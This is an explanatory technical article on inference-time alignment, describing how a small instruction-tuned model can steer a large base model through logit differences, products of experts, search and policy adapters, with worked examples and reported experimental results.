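# Steering a large unaligned language model with a small aligned one during generation

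## What does it mean to align a model while it generates text?

Inference-time alignment changes how a large language model behaves without retraining it. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The change happens in decoding, the procedure that turns the model's predictions into text one piece at a time. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) presents the idea as a lightweight alternative to further training, and describes current versions as mostly a kind of search, in which a reward model (a separate network that scores answers) steers generation towards high-scoring text. Another version replaces the reward model with a much smaller language model that has already been trained to follow instructions. While the large model generates text, the small one alters some of its choices. The aim is to combine the large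 model's knowledge with the small model's aligned behaviour, while training only the small one to follow instructions.

### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit, for how well it would fit next. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides each result by the total so that they sum to one. With zᵢ for the logit of token i:

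probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a model has only three tokens in its vocabulary. The text so far is "What is the capital of France?", and the logits are 3 for "What", 2 for "The" and 0 for "Thanks". Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. "What" would start another quiz question, and "The" would start an answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so this model would write another question every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would begin an answer about one time in four. Adding 2 to the logit for "The" raises its probability to 72 percent, and greedy decoding then begins an answer without any change to the model itself.

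Each chosen token is added to the text, and the model then scores the whole vocabulary again. Early choices therefore affect later ones, so a small change to the scores at the right moment can alter the whole reply. For example, in a reply about the capital of France, a model trained on basic geography will very probably continue "The" with "capital of France is Paris".

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of decoding methods, describes how greedy decoding can get stuck in repetition and how plain sampling can lose coherence because it picks very unlikely tokens too often. A common compromise is to divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature near zero reproduces greedy decoding, a temperature of one leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature above one flattens them.

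### What a base model does with a question

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. A model trained only this way is called a base model. It has learned facts, grammar, code and the layout of quizzes and forums, but its training did not reward it for doing what a reader asks. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, used the company's GPT-3 to illustrate this. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well produce more requests of the same sort, about climate change or the big bang, according to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

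Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give similar examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When they asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story prompts. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. They chose these prompts to illustrate this behavior, and GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. So the problem is often that the model follows instructions inconsistently, and the prompt's layout matters a good deal. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of a prompt ending "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". A base model may well continue with "Paris", because such text usually continues that way. Asking for a data record with one exact field and no other text is harder,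 because the model must obey several constraints at once.

Base models are also bad at stopping once they have answered a question. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) asked the base version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-2-70b, whether forcing people to change their passwords every few months helps with security. The model replied that this was a waste of time and money, then wrote a new instruction about protecting passwords and answered that too.

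This picture is partly out of date, because some newer base models already answer questions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested whether base models answer a question or continue it, and found that all of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models worked as chat models without a template, the formatting that normally marks off a user's message. One of the Qwen2.5-Math models averaged 33.1 percent on five mathematics benchmarks with no template and 24.2 percent with Qwen's own. The suspected reason is that its pretraining text already contained questions joined to answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also attributes the instruction-following of Qwen2.5 base models to pretraining on large amounts of synthetic data. Most of the steering experiments from 2023 and 2024 used other families, such as Llama-2 and Falcon. A small aligned model has less to add when the base model already answers questions,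 so the large gains in those experiments probably overstate what the same methods would do for a model like Qwen2.5.

### What alignment training changes

An aligned model starts as a base model and receives further training. Much later work followed the three-step recipe that Ouyang and colleagues used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers, using roughly 13,000 training prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning when the examples pair instructions with answers. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's weights so that the reward model gave its outputs higher scores. The last two steps together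 are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The contractors preferred outputs from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to outputs from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), one way to think about this is that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it has limited capacity to teach new ones.

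If that is right, a small model might learn most of the behaviour that alignment adds, and a large one might supply the knowledge. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) note that this division was a common intuition but had been little tested. They illustrate it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small aligned model responds with a place but names the wrong city. A large base model gets the facts right but does not keep to the question, and may give his year of birth instead. Combining the two should produce the right city. The example illustrates the aim of the approach, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary tasks divide as neatly.

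### A narrow sense of "alignment"

In AI safety, alignment can mean that a system's aims agree with human values or with the intentions of the people responsible for it. In research on steering with small models, the word usually has a narrower meaning. Fei and colleagues state in a footnote that they use it primarily for enabling models to follow instructions, not for conformity to human values or norms. They also acknowledge that the concept has broadened to cover hallucination (making things up) and ethical questions, and that they have not tested their method thoroughly on these.

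Ouyang and colleagues were similarly careful to describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. InstructGPT also followed most harmful instructions. Refusing such requests became a standard part of alignment later, and papers on steering usually test for it alongside helpfulness. In this literature, then, an "unaligned" large model is a base model. The word does not imply hidden or hostile goals, and success at steering a base model is little evidence of whether the same technique would restrain a model that had them.

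### Why leave the large model alone?

Papers in this area most often give cost as the reason for aligning a model during generation, although the InstructGPT figures show that alignment was cheap compared with pretraining. But a university group that downloads a large base model did not pay for its pretraining, and could not have, so the relevant comparison is with the group's own budget. Updating the weights of a very large model takes far more hardware than running it. In *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023) describe directly fine-tuning GPT-3 as extremely costly, and fine-tuning GPT-4 as out of reach for the wider research community.

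Alignment training also has to be repeated. Developers usually release a model family in several sizes, and Fei and colleagues point out that current practice aligns each size separately, with the reinforcement learning stage for one 405-billion-parameter model alone taking 11,776 GPU hours. Each new generation of base models then has to be aligned again. If one small aligned model could steer every larger model in its family, or in the next one, developers could avoid most of this repetition.

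Another reason to align a model during generation is that alignment training can have side effects. It lowered GPT-3's scores on some reading-comprehension and translation tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax" and could reduce but not quite remove. Leaving the weights unchanged keeps the original model intact, but the combined output may still lose some of its ability, because a small model can push a large one towards a worse token as easily as towards a better one.

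When a model's owner does not release the weights, what an outsider can do with the model depends on their level of access.

- With the weights, a user can fine-tune the model directly or run any of the steering methods. Llama-2 is an example.
- With the logits, or the probabilities computed from them, a user cannot retrain the model but can change the scores before choosing each token. Most steering with a small model needs this much.
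- With text only, a user can rewrite the prompt, or generate several complete answers and keep the best, but cannot reach the individual scores.

The middle level of access is less dependable than it looks. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) say their method suits "black-box" models, meaning models that hide their weights but reveal logits for the entire vocabulary. When they tried it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the interface returned log probabilities for only the top five tokens and did not let them continue a partly written reply, which limited them to multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. Welleck and colleagues found that providers increasingly withhold next-token probabilities altogether, partly for security. The case for steering a private model from outside is therefore weaker than the early papers suggest. The case is stronger for a large model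 with public weights that the user can run but cannot afford to train, or for a company that wants to steer its own model.

### From products of experts to nudging

The mathematics behind this kind of steering predates large language models. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed combining several probability models by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to one. A mixture, the more familiar method, averages the probabilities instead, so it cannot be sharper than the models in it. In a product, each "expert" can effectively rule out an outcome by giving it a very low probability. For sentences, Hinton imagined experts that would each enforce one small piece of linguistic knowledge, such as tense agreement. Sampling from such a product was hard because the rescaling ran over every possible complete output.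 A language model that picks one token at a time avoids most of this difficulty because it only rescales over its vocabulary at each step.

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to steering language models. It fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, on inoffensive internet comments to serve as the expert, and another on toxic comments to serve as the "anti-expert". At each step, the method subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the logits of an unmodified base model. In the paper's example, after the text "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the toxic model scores "her" higher than "his", and subtracting its scores moves the base model away from the violent continuation. The experts can only reorder tokens that are already reasonably likely under the base model,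 so they cannot introduce nonsense that it ranks very low.

The experiments showed that a small expert could steer a larger model. With GPT-2 Large as the base, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52 percent to about 12 percent with the smallest experts, and to about 13 percent with experts as large as the base model. The text became somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure, and the loss was larger with the small experts. On GPT-3 Ada, the same chance fell from 51.5 to 11 percent, even though the interface revealed only the 100 most probable tokens. These tests covered one attribute of short continuations, at most 20 tokens for GPT-2, which is a much narrower task than following arbitrary instructions.

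Three methods from 2023 and 2024 tried to take that further step. Lu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a small model, called a policy adapter, so that multiplying its next-token probabilities with those of a frozen large model raises a chosen reward. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a language model seen as a rule that assigns those probabilities. Emulated fine-tuning, from Mitchell and colleagues, and proxy-tuning, from Liu and colleagues in 2024, are two names for the same method, which subtracts a small model's logits before alignment from its logits after alignment and adds the difference to a large base model's logits. This is the DExperts formula with the small aligned model as the expert and its own base version as the anti-expert. Nudging, from Fei and colleagues, lets a small aligned model write the next word whenever the large base model gives even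 its most likely token a low probability.

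## How are the two models' predictions combined, and why should the result be aligned?

Policy adapters and the logit-difference methods both blend a small model's predictions with a large model's at every token. Nudging switches between the two models instead, so the formulas here do not cover it. Blending is hard because a small aligned model's predictions reflect its pretraining as well as its alignment.

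### Three formulas

Suppose all the models have read the same prompt and the same partial reply. For each token v in the vocabulary, let L(v) be its probability under the large base model, S(v) its probability under the small base model, and A(v) its probability under the small model after alignment. The main ways to combine them are:

- Average: w · L(v) + (1 − w) · A(v)
- Product of experts: L(v) · A(v) / Z
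- Logit difference: L(v) · [A(v) / S(v)]^α / Z

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1, α is the strength of the steering, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, α is normally 1.

The last formula multiplies probabilities, while the method adds logits, but Merchant and Levy (2025) prove in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* that the two are equivalent. A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token at a given step. Adding α times the logit difference therefore multiplies the large model's probability by the ratio A(v)/S(v) raised to the power α, and the rescaling removes the constants.

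So before rescaling, if alignment made a token three times as likely in the small model, the formula makes it three times as likely in the large one. If alignment didn't change the token's probability, the ratio is 1 and the formula doesn't change it in the large model either. Merchant and Levy used the formula for a different purpose, to make a large model forget particular facts, but their results illustrate how it can leave the model's other abilities mostly unchanged. When they made Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 forget a set of company takeovers, using α = 2, its score on a general-knowledge exam fell only from 77.9 to 77.6.

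*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging predictions with multiplying them on a range of text-generation tasks, and multiplying consistently did better. But the paper studied how best to pool several models or prompts, which is a different problem from transferring alignment from one model to another.

### The Yo-Yo Ma example

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of where Yo-Yo Ma was born. The correct answer is Paris. The example below uses the same question to show how the formulas differ, with invented probabilities and a vocabulary of only three tokens.

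| | "1955" | "Paris" | "Beijing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Small base model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Small aligned model | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average (w = 0.5) | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Product of experts | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Logit difference (α = 1) | 0.04 | 0.864 | 0.096 |

The large base model gives Paris nine times the probability of Beijing, but its most likely answer is the year. The small aligned model almost always gives a city, but it is as likely to choose the wrong one as the right one. The ratio A/S for the logit difference is 0.04/0.60, or one fifteenth, for "1955", and 0.48/0.20, or 2.4, for each city. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives the last row, which happens to sum to one already.

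Greedy decoding would output "Paris" with any of the three formulas. With sampling, the average would give a wrong answer 58 percent of the time, the product about 20 percent and the logit difference about 14 percent.

The product does worse than the logit difference because it counts pretraining twice. The small aligned model's probability is its base probability times the change from alignment: A(v) = S(v) · [A(v)/S(v)]. Multiplying by A(v) therefore brings in S(v), which reflects the small model's pretraining, on top of the large model's pretraining, while the logit difference divides S(v) out. In the example, S(v) favours "1955" over each city by three to one, and some of that preference survives in the product.

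This matters more when the small model is factually wrong. Suppose the small base model favoured Beijing, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, and alignment changed them by the same factors as before, to 0.04, 0.24 and 0.72. The logit difference would give the same answer as in the table, but the product would drop to 0.62 for Paris and rise to 0.21 for Beijing. Policy adapters can still use the product because their training optimises the combined output directly, so the small model can learn to compensate.

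### Why the difference should carry alignment over

The example shows that the logit difference can work, but a more general justification comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Alignment training usually tries to earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model. Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model gives to a whole reply y after a prompt x, π_ref for the base model, and r(x, y) for the reward. For each prompt, training looks for the π that maximises:

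average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model π has moved from the reference model π_ref. It is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over replies drawn from π. It is zero when the two models match and positive otherwise. β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

The best possible model has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

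In words, the ideal aligned model is the base model with each reply reweighted according to its reward. Solving this formula for π_ref and substituting the result into the objective gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

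The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which reply scores best. The log ratio of the aligned model's probability to the base model's therefore acts as an implied reward, and no separate reward model is needed.

The original alignment need not have used reinforcement learning. Mitchell and colleagues point out that any fine-tuned model is the optimum for a reward defined as the log ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. This makes the argument very general, but less informative than it first appears, because the implied reward covers everything that fine-tuning changed, including any undesirable behavior the model learned.

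Emulated fine-tuning keeps the small model's implied reward and swaps in a larger base model. With L, S and A now standing for the probabilities of whole replies:

π(y | x) = L(y | x) · [A(y | x) / S(y | x)] / Z(x)

If the large and small base models are the same model, L and S cancel and the formula returns the aligned model exactly. When the sizes differ, the formula relies on the small model's implied reward also suiting the large model, which the derivation does not guarantee.

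*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the small model's implied reward would rank all replies in the same order as the large model's. It assumes that the small aligned model's probabilities are proportional to those of an ideally aligned large model raised to some positive power, and that the same relation, with the same power, holds between the two base models. The small model's implied reward is then a positive multiple of the large model's, plus a constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

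These conditions are very strong. Taken literally, they require the small base model to rank every possible reply in the same order as the large model, which would leave the large model with little knowledge to add. Even the invented example doesn't meet them, because the large model can distinguish Paris from Beijing and the small base model cannot.

But the method can work without them. In the example, it works because alignment raised the probabilities of both cities by the same factor, which is roughly what aligning the large model should also do. Ding and colleagues allow for an error term and argue that the ranking stays the same if the error is small, but we can't determine mathematically whether the error is small.

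The method can fail because the logit difference cancels mistakes that the small model had before alignment, but not those it learned during alignment. If fine-tuning had moved the small model's probabilities from 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 to 0.04, 0.24 and 0.72, the logit difference would include the shift towards Beijing along with the aligned behaviour, and the combined probability of Paris would fall from 0.86 to 0.70.

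Formatting differences between the models can also cause problems. Merchant and Levy give the example of a large model writing a numbered list of stocks. If the small models predict a ticker symbol after "1." and the large model predicts something else, the difference between the small models' predictions at that step may be mostly noise. If only one of the small models shares the large model's format, the small models' predictions fail to cancel and the output can become unstable.

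### One token at a time

The formula is derived for whole replies, and using it exactly would require computing Z(x), a sum over every possible reply. Mitchell and colleagues instead apply it to each next token and rescale the probabilities over the vocabulary at every step.

The per-token version is an approximation because it divides at each step by a number that depends on what the model has already written. The exact formula divides the score of every reply to a prompt by the same number.

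Suppose a partial reply reaches a point where the large model favours tokens that alignment made much less likely. The weights L(v) · A(v)/S(v) will then sum to much less than one. The exact formula would lower the whole reply's probability because of this. The per-token version rescales the weights to sum to one, so the reply is not penalised for reaching a bad position.

Chan and colleagues use the product of experts to show how large the gap can be. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suited both. They generated 200 completions and scored each both by multiplying probabilities token by token, with rescaling, and by multiplying the probabilities of the whole strings.

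The token-by-token score gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". A word like "a" is a likely opening after either prompt, so the token-by-token method gives it a high score before later words show that the sentence names nobody. The researchers then compared both scores with GPT-2's probabilities after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-string scores. For the token-by-token scores it was 0.090, which is not distinguishable from zero.

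This is a toy case, and probably a hard one for the per-token approach, since the prompts point to largely different sets of people. The logit difference should be less affected. When both base models are the same and α is 1, the weights sum to one at every step and the approximation is exact.

The small model's ratios also partly account for how a reply will continue. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds on a result that the log ratio for a partial reply tracks the expected reward if the aligned model finishes it. An ideally aligned small model would therefore avoid openings that would lead it to a bad reply. But the ratio reflects how the small model would continue, and the large model may continue differently.

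### Scoring longer pieces of text

Zhou and colleagues' method addresses the per-token problem more directly by comparing longer pieces of text instead of adjusting individual tokens. The large model writes several short continuations on its own, and the small pair scores each partial reply by the log ratio log A − log S. The method keeps the best few, extends them, and repeats until the replies are complete. In the main experiments, it kept four partial replies at a time and sampled four five-token continuations for each.

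Zhou and colleagues also compared this search with emulated fine-tuning, using a pair of GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters to steer larger models. Emulated fine-tuning was better at writing positive film reviews once they had tuned its strength, but search was much better at summarising Reddit posts. They suggest that making a review positive mostly means changing single words, such as replacing "hate" with "love", while a good summary depends on choices that span many words. This seems plausible, but they compared the methods on only two tasks.

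They also steered large models that had already been instruction-tuned. Search guided by a pair of 7-billion-parameter models raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4 to 37.9 percent, even though the small models won only about 10 percent of the time. Emulated fine-tuning improved the strong models little, if at all.

W2S-AlignTree replaces this search with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree of partial replies and repeats four steps:

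1. Select a promising partial reply. The selection rule favours high scores, branches that the search has visited less often, and places where the large model is uncertain.
2. Let the large model write several continuations.
3. Score each new partial reply with the small pair's log ratio.
4. Pass the best score back up the tree, so that earlier branches reflect the best reply found below them.

When the search ends, the method ranks the most promising complete replies by their log ratios and returns the top one. When Ding and colleagues passed back the average score instead of the best one, Llama-3-8B's summarisation score fell from 2.18 to 1.46.

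The table shows their results for the base version of Llama-3-8B. Each row uses a separate reward model, so scores are comparable only within a row. The small aligned model was GPT-2 for sentiment and summarisation, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for following instructions.

| Task | Small aligned model alone | Llama-3-8B alone | Weak-to-strong search | W2S-AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 4.09 | 2.25 | 4.53 | 4.78 |
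| Summarisation | 0.12 | 1.57 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| Following instructions | 0.64 | −0.68 | −0.56 | −0.10 |

The summarisation result is the most encouraging. GPT-2 writes far worse summaries than Llama-3-8B, but its implied reward still helped the larger model choose better ones. On sentiment, tree search also came close to training the large models directly on preference data. Direct training scored higher for four of the five models tested, though only by 4.82 to 4.78 for Llama-3-8B.

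The results are much weaker on instruction following, the task closest to the purpose of steering a base model. Tree search improved Llama-3-8B, but the steered model still scored below the 1-billion-parameter aligned model used alone. The same was true of Llama-2-7b, and a second reward model gave the same ranking in both cases. Steering raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.90 to 1.33, but that model already scored above the small one without steering.

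A likely reason is that search can only choose among continuations that the large model writes. If a base model rarely answers the question, a handful of samples may contain no good answer. The logit difference can raise the probability of a token that the large model would almost never produce. When Liu and colleagues used proxy-tuning on arithmetic problems, over 99.7 percent of solutions put the final answer after four hash marks, a format only the small model had learned in training. Ding and colleagues did not compare against emulated fine-tuning or proxy-tuning, so the evidence that search improves on per-token steering still comes mainly from Zhou and colleagues' two tasks and their instruction-tuned models.

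### Errors on rare tokens

The power to lift unlikely tokens also creates a risk. Liu and colleagues note that one can regroup the logit-difference formula. With α = 1, it is the same as:

A(v) · [L(v) / S(v)] / Z

The method can be seen as starting with the small aligned model's probability for each token and correcting it by the ratio of the large base model's probability to the small base model's. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this ratio can be extremely large for tokens with very low probabilities, which models often estimate poorly.

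For example, suppose a stray token has a probability of 0.001 under the small aligned model, 0.01 under the large base model and 0.00001 under the small base model. The ratio L/S is 1,000, so the token's weight is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. If the weights of all the other tokens sum to about one, the stray token has roughly a 50 percent chance of being chosen, even though its probability is no more than 1 percent under either the small aligned model or the large base model.

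Dividing by a very small probability causes the problem. Whether the small base model gives a token a one in 100,000 or a one in 10,000 chance has almost no effect on the text it generates, but it changes the ratio tenfold.

Mitchell and colleagues tested a safeguard on Llama-2 models. At each step they took the small aligned model's most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to sum to more than a threshold p. They applied the ratio L/S to these tokens as usual and set it to 1 for all the others. GPT-4 then counted factual errors and rated helpfulness.

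| Threshold p | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

The paper describes the effect as a mild improvement, which is fair for helpfulness but too favorable for factual errors. Errors fell by about 4 percent at the loosest threshold, a drop small enough to be chance, and rose by about 16 or 17 percent at the tighter ones.

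One explanation for the rise is that the safeguard removes some of the large model's knowledge along with the noise. If the small aligned model assigns a low probability to the right city, a tight threshold stops the large model from correcting it. Large ratios on unlikely tokens cause some errors, but they also bring the large model's facts into the answer, and a fixed cut-off treats both cases the same way.

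### Strength as a dial

Setting α to 1 is a natural choice, but users can raise or lower it without retraining anything. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, α = 0 leaves the large base model unchanged, with a 60 percent chance of giving the year. That chance falls to 20 percent at α = 0.5, 4 percent at α = 1, and about 0.1 percent at α = 2. Raising α makes the model more likely to answer the question, but in this example it doesn't affect which city the model prefers. Paris stays nine times as likely as Beijing because alignment changed both cities' probabilities by the same factor.

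Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that raising the ratio π*/π_ref to a power λ gives the model that ideal training would have produced with β/λ in place of β. Doubling the strength λ therefore has the same effect as halving β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The method mixes the two models' logits as λ · aligned + (1 − λ) · reference. The proof applies to whole replies, but the method uses the same per-token approximation as emulated fine-tuning. Because it combines two versions of one model, it doesn't need to assume that a small model's reward suits a large one.

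They checked the approximation by training new models with different penalties and comparing them with realigned ones. Another language model judged their summaries of Reddit posts, and the results generally agreed well, even for λ between 2 and 10. The original penalty also appeared to have been too strong, since values of λ above 1 produced better summaries. A developer could therefore adjust λ to find a good penalty without training a model for each candidate, then retrain once.

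Very high values of λ degrade the text. A 7-billion-parameter chat model, asked how to make a fake credit card, gave instructions at λ = 0 and refused at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but words ran together and the sentence began to lose coherence. In another test, a model had to rewrite arguments about student debt as natural prose without adding anything. At λ = 0.011 it invented extra claims, at λ = 2 it kept to the arguments, and at λ = 5 it copied them word for word and added stray characters.

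Zhu, Xie and colleagues, in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, extend the idea in two directions. One is to train a model to imitate the blended predictions, so that it no longer needs two models when it runs. They tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a version of it that developers had trained further on mathematics. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, peaked a little above full strength:

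| λ | 0 (original) | 0.5 | 1 (further-trained version) | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 29.6 |
| Reduction in tokens (%) | 0 | 17.4 | 33.9 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 47.8 | 50.8 |

The token figures cover three mathematics tests. Answers kept getting shorter as λ rose, but the gain in accuracy was gone by λ = 10. The competition has only 30 problems, so the exact peak may not be meaningful, but the decline at high λ is clear.

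Their other extension keeps λ adjustable while the model runs. They add one trainable layer to the bottom of a model, pass the input through both the new layer and the original route, and blend the two sets of logits at the end. For Qwen2.5-7B, raising λ from 1 to 2 improved the score on the first turn of a conversation from 8.21 to 8.51 out of 10, but lowered the second-turn score from 6.70 to 5.58. Decoding-time realignment with two complete models scored 8.28 on the second turn at λ = 2, so the drop may be due more to the added layer than to the higher λ.

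When a small pair steers a larger model, raising α also magnifies the small models' errors. A mistaken ratio of 100 between their probabilities becomes 10,000 at α = 2. Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning with α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Truthfulness kept rising with α, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, perhaps because the model increasingly declined to answer. The best setting also varies by task. In Zhou and colleagues' film-review test, emulated fine-tuning did best at a strength of 4, the highest they tried.

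## How is a policy adapter trained, and how well did it work?

The logit-difference methods use what a small model learned when it was aligned without the large model. Lu and colleagues instead train a policy adapter in combination with a large model.

### The training loop

1. Freeze the large model, which the paper calls the base policy. Start the adapter as a copy of a smaller pretrained model with the same vocabulary. In most of the experiments this was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters.
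2. Feed both models a prompt. At each step, multiply their probabilities, rescale, and sample a token from the result.
3. Score the finished text with the reward function.
4. Adjust the adapter's weights so that high-scoring texts become more likely under the combination. The large model's weights stay as they were.
5. Repeat, for 18,000 steps in the toxicity experiment.

Step 4 needs a reinforcement learning algorithm. The main experiments used *Quark*, which Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) designed for training a whole model directly. Quark sorts the sampled texts into groups by reward, using five groups in the toxicity test. It puts a marker for the group in front of each prompt and trains the model to reproduce the texts that go with each marker, so the model learns from bad samples as well as good ones. A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from the original. To generate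 text, Quark uses the marker for the best group. The choice of algorithm seems to matter little for adapters, since two alternatives, including the PPO algorithm used for InstructGPT, gave almost the same toxicity scores.

### Why the adapter only has to learn a correction

The reward depends on the combined text, so the adapter only has to supply what the large model lacks. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, an adapter could match the result of the logit difference by giving "1955", "Paris" and "Beijing" probabilities of about 0.014, 0.493 and 0.493. On its own, this adapter would name the wrong city about half the time. That doesn't matter when its probabilities are multiplied by the large model's, because the adapter only has to make a city more likely than a year, and the large model's probabilities determine which city.

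The ideal aligned model gives each reply a probability proportional to the base model's probability times exp(r/β). If the large model supplies the base probability, the ideal adapter's probabilities are proportional to exp(r/β). The adapter would then give two replies with the same reward the same probability, even if one were fluent and the other garbled, and the large model would have to rule out the garbled one. Real adapters start as ordinary language models and probably never reach this ideal, but their training doesn't require them to become usable assistants.

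### A stand-in for GPT-3

Reinforcement learning needs many samples, and every sampled token would require a pass through the large model. This was too expensive for GPT-3, so Lu and colleagues trained the adapter alongside a smaller "approximate policy". In some runs this was GPT-2 XL, and in others it was a distilled model, a copy of GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on GPT-3's outputs. After training, they discarded the approximate policy and multiplied the adapter's probabilities by GPT-3's.

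The adapter has then learned to correct the stand-in rather than GPT-3, so it should work on GPT-3 only to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. Some of the experiments test this directly by comparing both kinds of stand-in.

The "GPT-3" in these experiments was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. The experiments therefore mostly test whether an adapter can add one particular behaviour to a large model, and provide less evidence about whether it can turn a base model into an assistant.

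### Toxicity

The toxicity test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 prompts designed to draw out offensive text. The model wrote 25 continuations of each test prompt, and Perspective API, a Google service, scored each one for toxicity from 0 to 1. The main measure is the highest score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 XL predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent writing.

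| Large model | Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | None | 0.527 | 52.0 | 11.31 |
| GPT-2 Large | DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8 | 32.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | Direct training with Quark | 0.196 | 3.5 | 12.47 |
| GPT-2 Large | Policy adapter | 0.138 | 3.1 | 11.94 |
| GPT-3 | None | 0.275 | 19.7 | 10.65 |
| GPT-3 | Ten examples in the prompt | 0.208 | 14.5 | 17.83 |
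| GPT-3 | DExperts | 0.223 | 11.2 | 23.41 |
| GPT-3 | Adapter reused from GPT-2 | 0.150 | 5.6 | 10.34 |
| GPT-3 | Adapter trained with distilled stand-in | 0.101 | 2.8 | 12.68 |

On GPT-2, the adapter beat direct training of the whole model. The result is less surprising given that the adapter was a GPT-2 Large, the same size as the model it steered, so the combination had twice as many parameters as the directly trained model.

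The GPT-2 rows also mix measurements from different years. The scores for plain GPT-2 and DExperts date from 2021. Lu and colleagues' Quark paper copied them and added its own scores, obtained from Perspective API between January and May 2022. The adapter paper then copied the whole set. Google updates the API, so the same text can score differently from one year to the next. These updates could hardly explain a fall from 0.527 to 0.138, but they might explain some of the difference between 0.196 and 0.138.

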